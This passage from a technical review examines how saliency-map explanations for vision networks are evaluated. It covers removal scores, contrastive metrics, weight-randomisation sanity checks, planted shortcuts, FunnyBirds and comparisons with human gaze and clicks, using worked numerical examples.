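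Unlike ROAD, SaCo takes account of the size of the map's values, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. Nothing in it is specific to transformers, but Wu and colleagues tested it on three ViTs. The averages on ImageNet depend noticeably on the number of groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
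| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT, another transformer method | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

ATTCAT scores slightly below raw attention with five groups but almost ties for first place with 20. The advantage of methods that use the gradient is more stable. With ten groups, adding the gradient to the last layer's attention raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, and also combining all the layers raised it to 0.456. In Chefer and colleagues' own masking tests, rollout came close to their 2020 method, but SaCo separates the two clearly.

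SaCo agrees only weakly with the older scores. Its rank correlation with each of four older scores was between 0.18 and 0.22, while those four had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the older scores neglect faithfulness. An equally good explanation is that removing groups separately measures something different from removing them cumulatively.

This difference is a problem for SaCo when cues are redundant. In the fire engine example, removing any single region leaves the confidence at 0.9, so every comparison is a tie. SaCo counts ties as correct, so every map gets a perfect score of 1, even one that ranks the sky as most important. Exact ties must be rare in a real network, but when cues overlap heavily, tiny differences in confidence would determine the score.

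FocusViT, by Ali and colleagues, uses a removal score to build its saliency map. It tries different starting layers on a validation set, keeps the one with the best insertion or deletion score, and skips the layers before it. This is more principled than always skipping a fixed number of layers, but weaknesses in the score also affect the map. For example, if early layers contain a second, redundant cue, including them may not improve the insertion score, so the method may skip them.

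In Ali and colleagues' final evaluation, FocusViT scored 0.03 to 0.16, out of a possible 1, on faithfulness correlation, which compares the map's values with the change in output when a test removes pixels. FocusViT ranked first of six methods on all five datasets, but the comparison leaves out several recent transformer methods that the article discusses. The evaluation also does not report insertion or deletion.

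Ali and colleagues' sparseness results seem to contradict their definition of the measure. They define sparseness as how concentrated a map is, but they count lower values as better and describe their maps as sparser. FocusViT had the lowest value on all five datasets, for instance 0.12 on flowers against 0.55 for Grad-CAM, so by that definition its maps would be the most spread out of the six.

### "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih tzu?"

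All these scores track the model's confidence in a single class. Elisha and colleagues argue that people often want a saliency map to answer a different question. Their Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy sorts the possible questions along two axes. The reference frame separates "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih tzu?", and granularity separates "why husky?" from "why dog?"

The right saliency map can depend on the question. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a probability of 0.80 for "husky" and 0.10 for "shih tzu". Hiding the muzzle lowers these to 0.30 and 0.05, while hiding the fur markings changes them to 0.40 and 0.45. A deletion test ranks the muzzle first, because hiding it lowers the husky probability by 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the markings. But the markings matter more to the choice between husky and shih tzu, because hiding them puts shih tzu ahead,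 whereas the muzzle is mostly evidence that the photograph shows a dog.

To make a contrastive map, Elisha and colleagues replace the class score in an existing method with the difference between two class scores, $S_A - S_B$. For a group of classes, such as all dogs, they add up the scores of the classes in it. Taking the difference also cancels the shared function in Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to gradient maps, a benefit that Elisha and colleagues do not mention.

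They then define four metrics. To compute each one, they black out the map's top pixels in steps from 10% to 90% and take the area under a curve. In the table, $f$ is a probability after removal, $\Delta f$ is its change from the original image, and $\bar f$ is an average over a group. $A$ is the predicted class, $B$ is a rival class, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ are groups of classes.

| Question | Metric | Quantity under the curve |
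|---|---|---|
| Why husky and not shih tzu? | Contrastive contrastivity score | $f_A - f_B$ |
| Why husky and not another dog? | Class group contrastivity | $\tfrac12(\Delta\bar f_{G_A} - \Delta f_A)$ |
| Why dog? | Pointwise group score | $-\Delta\bar f_{G_A}$ |
| Why dog and not cat? | Contrastive group score | $\tfrac12(\Delta\bar f_{G_B} - \Delta\bar f_{G_A})$ |

For the shih tzu question, the test removes the pixels that favour the rival, so a good map leaves the husky well ahead. For the question about other dogs, $G_A$ excludes the husky. Higher scores are better on all four.

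Elisha and colleagues applied the metrics to two CNNs and two ViTs on three datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that accumulates gradients across several layers, came first throughout. Three of the four researchers had helped develop it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 25.1 on questions of the husky-and-shih-tzu type, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients.

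They also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas do not support comparing scores across metrics. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most one, so the average in the pointwise group score cannot exceed 0.2, or 20%. The reported values of around 46 must therefore be on a different scale, even if they are percentages.

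The distinction between questions is sound, but the four metrics have so far made little difference to the choice of method. On ImageNet, all four metrics rank the five methods for ResNet-50 in the same order, and the same is true of the five methods for ViT-B. Ordinary deletion gives nearly the same order for ResNet-50, with two pairs of adjacent methods swapped. Each method had been adapted to each question before the test, so this may mean only that a method that does well on one question does well on the others. The maps are still not interchangeable, because a deletion score for a "why husky?" map does not show why the network preferred a husky to a shih tzu.

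## Tests with scrambled networks and planted cues

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what the network had learned, rather than damaging the picture as a removal test does, and checked whether the saliency map changed. A map that stays the same can't have been showing anything the network learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight randomisation test starts with a trained network and its map for a picture. It replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and redraws the map. It then continues down the network, scrambling one more layer and redrawing the map each time, until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages to Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.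 In a second version of the test, they scrambled one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

The label randomisation test trains a new network of the same design on the same pictures but with shuffled labels, so the network can only memorise which label goes with which picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though they did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a saliency method draws the same map for this network as for one trained on the real labels, it cannot explain how the pictures relate to the labels.

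Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compared edge directions in the two maps, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with pure noise, and all four results were close to zero.

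Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. On all the networks, the maps from these two methods barely changed, however many layers had random weights. In one example from Adebayo and colleagues, a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray produced virtually the same guided backpropagation map with trained weights and with completely random ones.

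For some other methods, the result depended on the measure. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, and the unsigned rank correlation and SSIM stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Integrated Gradients multiplies its summed gradients by the difference between the picture and a baseline, usually a black image, so the picture is visible in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left out this factor in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), and SSIM after scrambling was little more than half as high.

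Grad-CAM's passing result also looks less secure when the similarity between maps is measured with SSIM. On Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Why a map can look right without the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no network and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They explain the resemblance with a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get its output $l$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

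$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside an evenly coloured area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes and so does the gradient. This happens with almost any weights, including random ones, so the map traces outlines before the network has learned anything.

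A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map is likely to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

### When a map should stay the same

An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. A trained network should use the digit, but a random network will also respond to it, because there is nothing else in the picture. An accurate method could therefore highlight the digit for both. Yona and Greenfeld raise this objection to tests with scrambled networks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photographs often show a single centred object.

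They designed tasks for which trained and random networks should produce different maps. In one task, they combined two small ImageNet pictures, for example an espresso and a baboon, into one image. The label depended only on the picture from one group of classes, here the espresso. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after fine-tuning. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, as did the ordinary gradient.

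Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, but this evidence is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. The method still fails the test for the X-ray network, where the map was the same with and without learning. It therefore makes sense to run the test on the network and the kind of picture that need explaining.

Results on object detectors support this advice. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three detectors with four methods and scored how the maps changed. On EfficientDet-D0, each of the four methods scored 7 points. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to alter, so the method gives the ordinary gradient. The same should apply to most vision transformers,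 which use a smoother function in place of ReLU.

The order in which the test scrambles layers causes another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the test starts from the last layer, so the early layers stay intact for most of it. If these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights, and an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after the later layers are scrambled. Skip connections preserve even more of the original computation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the map hardly changed, which was correct because the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.

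Strong activations also tend to keep their influence after the weights are randomized. Suppose half the inputs to a neuron are at least ten times as strong as the other half, and the test draws new weights from a bell curve centred on zero. Binder and colleagues proved that the weak half then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive result than the strong half. A region that produced strong activations in the intact layers will therefore probably still dominate the map.

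Binder and colleagues also found that the similarity measures reward noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero too. A method that drew fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible score. Input gradients are noisy, which helps explain why they did so well in the weight test and yet did worse than guided backpropagation when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map ranked highest. They conclude that the weight test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but cannot rank methods that pass.

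### Repairs to the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing the trained and scrambled networks. It also scrambles from the first layer upwards. With this version, gradient methods lost some of their advantage, and on VGG-16 the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

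Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the map after full randomisation. The idea is that a random network's map should be more disordered, so $q$ should be positive. If 90% of the pixels start in one bin and 10% in another, $\xi$ is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split even, $\xi$ rises to 0.69 and $q$ is about 1.1.

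This version doesn't account for where the values are in the map. If scrambling the network moved the brightest tenth of the map from the dog to the lawn and changed nothing else, $q$ would be zero, the same score a method would get if its map didn't depend on the network.

The new versions changed the ranking of methods considerably. Efficient MPRT placed guided backpropagation above the ordinary gradient, the opposite of the 2018 result. In some settings, a map of random numbers narrowly outranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of each version of the test by checking whether its results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, at least one new version scored higher than the original, though often by very little, and the highest score was 0.74 out of 1. The maps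 from every saliency method they tested changed to some degree when the weights did, so all the methods passed in the limited sense that Binder and colleagues recommend.

SplitLRP, a recent method, still comes close to failing the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 left SplitLRP's maps almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity was expected because the convolutional layers were intact. But the last layers turn the network's features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain much about why the network chose one class over another.

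### What a smooth map would have to show

Most human-inspired maps are smooth, which can make the result of a weight test hard to interpret. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a smooth saliency map built into its design. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in the new and original maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The two maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. RISE also had a cosine similarity close to 1, although its ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

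Cosine similarity is unsuitable here because any two maps with broad positive values score highly. For example, one map might have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 on four patches, and another 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second map ranks the patches in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is −1.

Inspecting the maps by eye is no better a safeguard. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), scrambling the attention layers of a small ViT visibly destroyed the maps. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the change would also have occurred with a different random set of weights or a different picture.

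Panda and colleagues published FovEx without a weight test, and a convincing one would need several controls. FovEx starts its searches at random positions, so two runs on the same trained network give different maps. Scrambling the weights should change the map more than a second run does. The similarity between the trained and scrambled networks' maps should also drop to about the level that ten blobs placed without using the network would give. That level won't be zero, because wide blobs overlap easily, particularly if both sets lie near the centre. Comparing the fixation points as well as the finished maps would make a real difference easier to see. Efficient MPRT would help little, because it compares the spread of values in the maps, and ten equal blobs can have much the same spread wherever they land.

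One reason to expect some similarity is that the FovEx search ignores pixels where the picture is already smooth, much as an edge detector does. Even with a random network, only detailed regions can affect where the window moves. In a photograph of a sharp dog against a soft background, those regions are mostly on the dog.

HAG-XAI needs another control, because training fits its eight parameters to human gaze. A researcher could refit them on a network with random weights. If the new maps matched gaze almost as well as the original maps did, the match would come mainly from the blurring and contrasts in the photograph, not from what the network had learned.

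### What a pass leaves open

A map can pass the randomisation tests and still be completely wrong about the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. If someone reverses the sign of every value in the input-gradient maps of both the trained and the scrambled network, the lowest values become the highest, but the rank correlation between the two maps stays the same. The reversed map therefore passes whenever the original does.

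Srinivas and Fleuret describe a less artificial case, a softmax shift that can move a gradient map from the grass to the dog's face without changing any prediction. The network's weights produce the shift, so scrambling the weights changes the map. The weight test would therefore pass a map that misrepresents what the network uses.

### Shortcuts planted by the experimenter

To check whether a saliency map is correct, a researcher needs to know what the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld knew this for their picture pairs, since only one of the two pictures determined the label. A researcher can also plant a shortcut by adding a watermark to every training picture of one class. If adding or removing the watermark then changes the trained network's prediction, a good map should highlight the watermark.

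This test is easy for the viewer, who knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder and more realistic case in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted chosen artefacts in partly synthetic datasets and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, measures of how strongly a named concept (such as stripes) affects a class, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

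None of the three was effective at revealing an unknown shortcut, and the worst results were for cues that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur of the background. Even an accurate saliency map would be of limited help with the blur. It might highlight the background, but a heat map shows only where a cue is, so the viewer would probably suspect the trees or the lawn. With a network that relies on blur, FovEx could also supply the shortcut itself, because it blurs most of the picture before it starts to search.

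Saliency maps also highlighted planted cues that the network didn't use. These false alarms matter as much as the missed shortcuts, because if a map sometimes highlights a watermark the network ignores, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Broad maps seem especially prone to false alarms because they also highlight whatever lies next to the object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing any types of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice the differences that the score detects between faulty and healthy networks, because they usually have no healthy version of their network for comparison.

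### FunnyBirds and networks with a built-in answer

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset for testing explanations, with 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, each chosen from a few designs. The software that draws the birds can also leave out a part, such as the beak, without leaving a grey patch or silhouette in its place.

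Leaving out a part could still confuse a network that had only seen complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues included incomplete birds in the training set. When the remaining parts fit several species, training treats them all as equally correct. Hooker and colleagues addressed the same problem by retraining, but this approach avoids it without changing the network under test.

In the single-deletion test, a computer redraws the bird without one part and records how far the class score falls. It repeats this for each part, adds up the saliency map's values inside each part, and calculates the correlation between these sums and the score drops. The drops show which parts this particular network relies on. Hesse and colleagues applied this and their other tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

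Another of their tests depends less on the network. It finds which sets of parts are enough to identify a species, then scores the map on how well it covers the set it fits best. Suppose the beak and tail are enough for a certain species, and so are the wings and feet. A map that highlights the beak and tail gets a full score even if the network used the wings and feet. Highlighting all five parts also gets a full score, so a separate test penalises maps for including irrelevant parts.

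Hesse and colleagues use the term "ground truth" cautiously, because removing parts one at a time treats each part as if it worked alone, so redundant parts, like the fire engine's ladder and bodywork, can seem unimportant. The birds are also a limited test of background shortcuts, because the background objects are random and carry no information about the species.

A vision transformer can be designed so that its saliency map is part of the calculation of the class score. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduced the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which stops the patches from exchanging information through attention. Only the classification token collects information from them, and it does so by addition. The class score is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the patches, apart from some pooling of neighbouring patches and constant terms that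 HiT shares out equally. Arranged as a grid, these contributions form the saliency map.

Even this exact map does not fully predict the effect of removing a patch, because attention weights add up to one and removing one patch changes the weights of the others. HiT could still be a useful test case for methods such as FovEx, since researchers could compare the maps these methods produce with the actual contributions. A good result on HiT would not guarantee one on an ordinary ViT, where patches exchange information in every block.

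### When the shortcut lies on the object

Planted watermarks usually sit in a corner, where a human-like map would miss them. A shortcut on the object itself is harder to find. In a hypothetical example, two networks are trained to tell huskies from wolves. The huskies were all photographed at a shelter with a flash, which left a bright glint in their eyes, while the wolves were photographed in daylight. One network learns the shape and colour of a husky's eyes, and the other learns the glint.

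| Change to a flash photograph of a husky | Probability of "husky", network using eye shape | Probability of "husky", network using the glint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hide the eyes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hide the rest of the head | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hide the background | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Remove the glint but keep the eyes | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The first four rows are identical, so a removal test would give both networks the same map, with the eyes ranked first. That map is faithful to both networks, and it is human-like because people look at an animal's eyes. It would score well on deletion and on similarity to gaze, and it could easily pass the weight test. The neural harmonizer would do little to correct the second network, because its gradient is already concentrated where people look.

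The networks differ only in the last row. Finding the fault requires changing a property of the region without removing the region, or testing the network on huskies photographed in daylight. Adding a glint to a wolf's eyes would also be a good check.

### A mathematical limit on some saliency methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output, measured from a baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others', the map for that model is the sum of the other two maps. The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily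 meet.

For example, suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, and both output 0 when its brightness is 0 and 0.6 when its brightness is 0.5. Completeness requires the pixel's score to be 0.6 for both models. But if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, the first model's output rises to 0.8 and the second's falls to 0.1. Because the score is the same for both, using it to predict the effect of brightening the pixel is no better than guessing. A rich class of models contains many such pairs.

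The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction by averaging each feature's effect over different combinations of the others. It does not cover most of the methods in the earlier sections. The signed input gradient and RISE are linear but not complete, and the gradient by definition describes the effect of a very small change. Grad-CAM and HAG-XAI discard negative values, which breaks linearity, and FovEx rescales a sum of equal blobs. Falling outside the theorem is no evidence in these methods' favour, since researchers introduced completeness to make maps more meaningful.

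Even for the methods it covers, the result shows that they can fail, not that they fail on every trained network or every question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes the failure to the unsurprising fact that a linear summary cannot capture a model made of many different linear pieces. The paper adds a more troubling result: scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

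Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out. For instance, to learn whether a watermark affects the prediction, one can add it to some pictures, remove it from others and compare the outputs. This can work better than a complicated saliency method, but someone first has to suspect that the watermark matters.

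## Comparisons with where people look and click

With FunnyBirds and planted watermarks, researchers know the right answer in advance. They don't for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network, so many studies use people as the standard. These studies record where people look or click, then score a saliency map by how closely it matches. The human data describe only people's behavior, which depends on what they were doing at the time, though some studies call the data ground truth.

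### What human attention maps record

Panda and colleagues tested FovEx with gaze data from MIT1003, collected as people viewed photographs freely, without having to name or find anything. The viewers' fixations mark whatever drew their attention, which may have little to do with any label. For example, someone may recognise a tennis court at first glance, then spend the next few seconds looking at the player's face.

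In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 62 people during two tasks, naming the object in a picture and explaining the label. This experiment supplied the gaze data for HAG-XAI's classifiers. Its 160 pictures covered 20 categories, such as harp, snail and sofa. People looked around more when explaining. Qi and colleagues had expected this because people can stop looking once they have enough evidence for a label, whereas a good explanation covers everything relevant.

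People also differed in how they looked at images while explaining them. One group kept their eyes on the object and wrote about concepts, which made the label easier to infer. The other group looked around more widely and described what they saw, and experts rated these explanations as more useful to someone new to the category. Saliency maps for a ResNet-50 were most similar to the wide-ranging gaze, and RISE matched people better than Grad-CAM did. Qi and colleagues suggest that perturbation methods such as RISE reveal observable causes, which people prefer in explanations. RISE may also match better because its maps and wide-ranging gaze both cover a lot of the picture, so they overlap easily. Blurring the Grad-CAM maps to the same extent would help to separate these two possibilities.

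Even gaze from a matching task does not record everything a person used. Each picture in this experiment spanned about 10 by 12 degrees of visual angle, and the fovea covers only about two. A person can see that a lawn is green without looking straight at it. Gaze maps therefore tend to miss the same kind of evidence as FovEx, which assigns no importance to evidence that remains in the blurred image.

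Clicks are more deliberate than eye movements. In Clicktionary and ClickMe, the two games that Fel and colleagues relied on, a player selects parts of a picture, which appear on a blank canvas for a partner who has to recognise the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, and selected little background.

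Clicktionary players had a human partner, but the game covered only 200 pictures. ClickMe covered 196,499 and used VGG16, the CNN from earlier sections, as the partner. Players succeed by revealing what VGG16 can recognise, so some of their clicks may reflect what works for a CNN rather than what a person would find important. A network's agreement with ClickMe could then partly be agreement with VGG16.

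### Two scores for agreement

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how high a map is at the points where people looked. It subtracts the map's mean $\mu_S$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and averages the result over the $N$ fixations $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(p_i)-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

Take the photograph of a dog on grass again, divided into four equal areas. A map gives 0.8 to the face, 0.4 to the body, and 0.2 each to the grass and the sky. Its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation 0.245, so the standardised values are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If six of ten fixations land on the face, three on the body and one on the grass, then

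$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{6(1.63)+3(0)+1(-0.82)}{10} \approx 0.90$$

Fixations scattered evenly over the picture would give a score of zero. A map with 0.8 on the grass, 0.4 on the face and 0.2 on the rest scores −0.08, even though it would be the more accurate map for a classifier that relies on the grass.

AUC-Judd treats the map as a detector of fixations. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of fixated points above the threshold against the share of other pixels above it. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated point has a higher value than a randomly chosen other pixel, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The two maps of the dog score about 0.74 and 0.54.

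AUC-Judd depends only on the order of the map's values, whereas NSS also depends on their size. A few very bright spots in the background increase the standard deviation and so reduce the NSS of an otherwise good map. NSS values from different studies are not directly comparable because some studies count the recorded points as fixations, while others count the highest 5% of a smoothed human map.

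### Eighty-four networks against human clicks

Before introducing the neural harmonizer, Fel and colleagues measured how well 84 existing networks agreed with people. The networks included CNNs, ViTs, networks trained without labels and networks trained to resist noise or attacks. The alignment score, also used in the harmonizer experiment, compares a network's input gradient with the ClickMe map and counts the agreement between players as 100%.

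DenseNet121, a CNN, had the highest agreement, 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22%, about the same as that of BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%.

As a control, Fel and colleagues also averaged the ClickMe maps into one map, the same for every picture, and compared it with each individual human map. The average map was brightest near the middle, which reflects centre bias, the tendency of human attention and photographed objects to lie near the centre of a picture. The networks' gradient maps, which were made separately for each picture, matched the individual human maps better than the average map did for only 42 of the 84 networks.

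The result is less damning than it sounds, because the average map is smooth, while gradient maps are noisy and noise lowers correlations. If independent noise made up 80% of a map's variance, the map's correlation with anything else would be $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of its noise-free value, so DenseNet121's 0.25 would be 0.56 without the noise. Blurring all the gradient maps before comparing them would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

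### Is the network or the map to blame?

Fel and colleagues used input gradients because they needed one method that worked on all 84 networks without special settings. Using one method makes the comparison consistent, but a low score can mean either that the network uses different evidence from people or that the gradient describes the network badly.

The harmonizer experiment provides good evidence against the gradient. For the same ordinary ViT, attention rollout agreed with ClickMe about twice as closely as the input gradient did. Rollout's correlation of 0.393 was also higher than any of the 84 networks achieved with gradients.

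In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) found an even larger spread in a vision-language model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. GLIMPSE takes Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule, which multiplies attention by its gradient, and extends it to whole written answers. It gives more weight to later layers and to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It then combines the maps for all the words in the answer, giving more weight to words that the model produced confidently and that relate closely to the question. Shen compared the maps with VQA-HAT, a collection of human attention maps for questions about pictures.

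| Method | NSS ↑ | Rank correlation ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| 2021 rule, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| 2021 rule, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |

All six rows describe one model. When Shen removed the extra weight on later layers, GLIMPSE's correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167. A researcher could therefore call this model human-like or the opposite, depending on one setting in the explanation. Shen criticises an earlier study for doing something similar when it took a correlation of −0.20 to mean that such models attend to quite different places than people do. However, the two studies used different models, and Shen reports the settings that gave the best scores, which probably overstates how well GLIMPSE performs.

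Fel and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were less human-like in their experiment with partly hidden pictures. That experiment compares decisions and needs no saliency map, so the gradient is not the whole cause of the trade-off. They found the same trade-off with Clicktionary, so VGG16's role in ClickMe cannot be the whole cause either.

A researcher can avoid choosing a saliency method by running a removal test on the human map as if it were an explanation. If hiding what people looked at harms the prediction more than hiding what any saliency map marks, the network depends heavily on the regions people use. Liu and colleagues ran this test before fitting HAG-XAI, and human maps did worse than Grad-CAM for classifiers but usually better than existing methods for detectors. In Shen's experiment, human maps did better than all six methods. With the top 30% of patches removed,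 the normalised deletion score was 0.589 for human maps, 0.617 for GLIMPSE and 0.719 for the next best method (lower is better). This is strong evidence that the model relied on much the same regions as people when answering these questions.

Comparisons between types of network are especially hard to interpret when each type needs its own saliency method. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared CNNs, ViTs and Vision Mamba, a design that passes a running summary along the sequence of patches. They trained the networks only to classify, then compared the networks' saliency maps with eye-tracking data for birds, facial expressions and chest X-rays. The CNNs' maps were diffuse and correlated well with gaze in general settings, while the ViTs' maps picked out small details.

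These differences may come from the explanation methods rather than the models. Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM and two related methods for the CNNs. Grad-CAM produces soft blobs for almost any CNN. For the other two types of model, they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. A perturbation method such as RISE could run on all three types and would make the comparison fairer.

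Their result for Vision Mamba also shows how much the similarity measure matters. On natural pictures, its maps overlapped almost perfectly with human gaze but had almost no linear correlation with it. This can easily happen when both maps are spread out. Suppose people's attention is split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% over four regions and the network's map is split 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. The two maps overlap by 90%, and their Jensen-Shannon similarity, one of the overlap measures in the study, is about 0.99 if defined as one minus the divergence. Their correlation is exactly zero. A high overlap score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an evenly spread map.

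Even a perfect match between a saliency map and where people look or click would show only that the locations agree. Fel considers this a basic weakness of saliency maps, which show where in an image a network gets the information it uses but not what it detects there. For example, the network described earlier that relied on the glint in a husky's eyes could match human gaze very well.

### FovEx's match with human gaze

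Panda and colleagues compared seven methods with the human maps in MIT1003, using the same ViT-B/16 as in their main tests:

| Method | NSS ↑ | AUC-Judd ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| RISE | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.620 | 0.670 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.558 |
| Class embedding projection | 0.123 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.037 | 0.509 |

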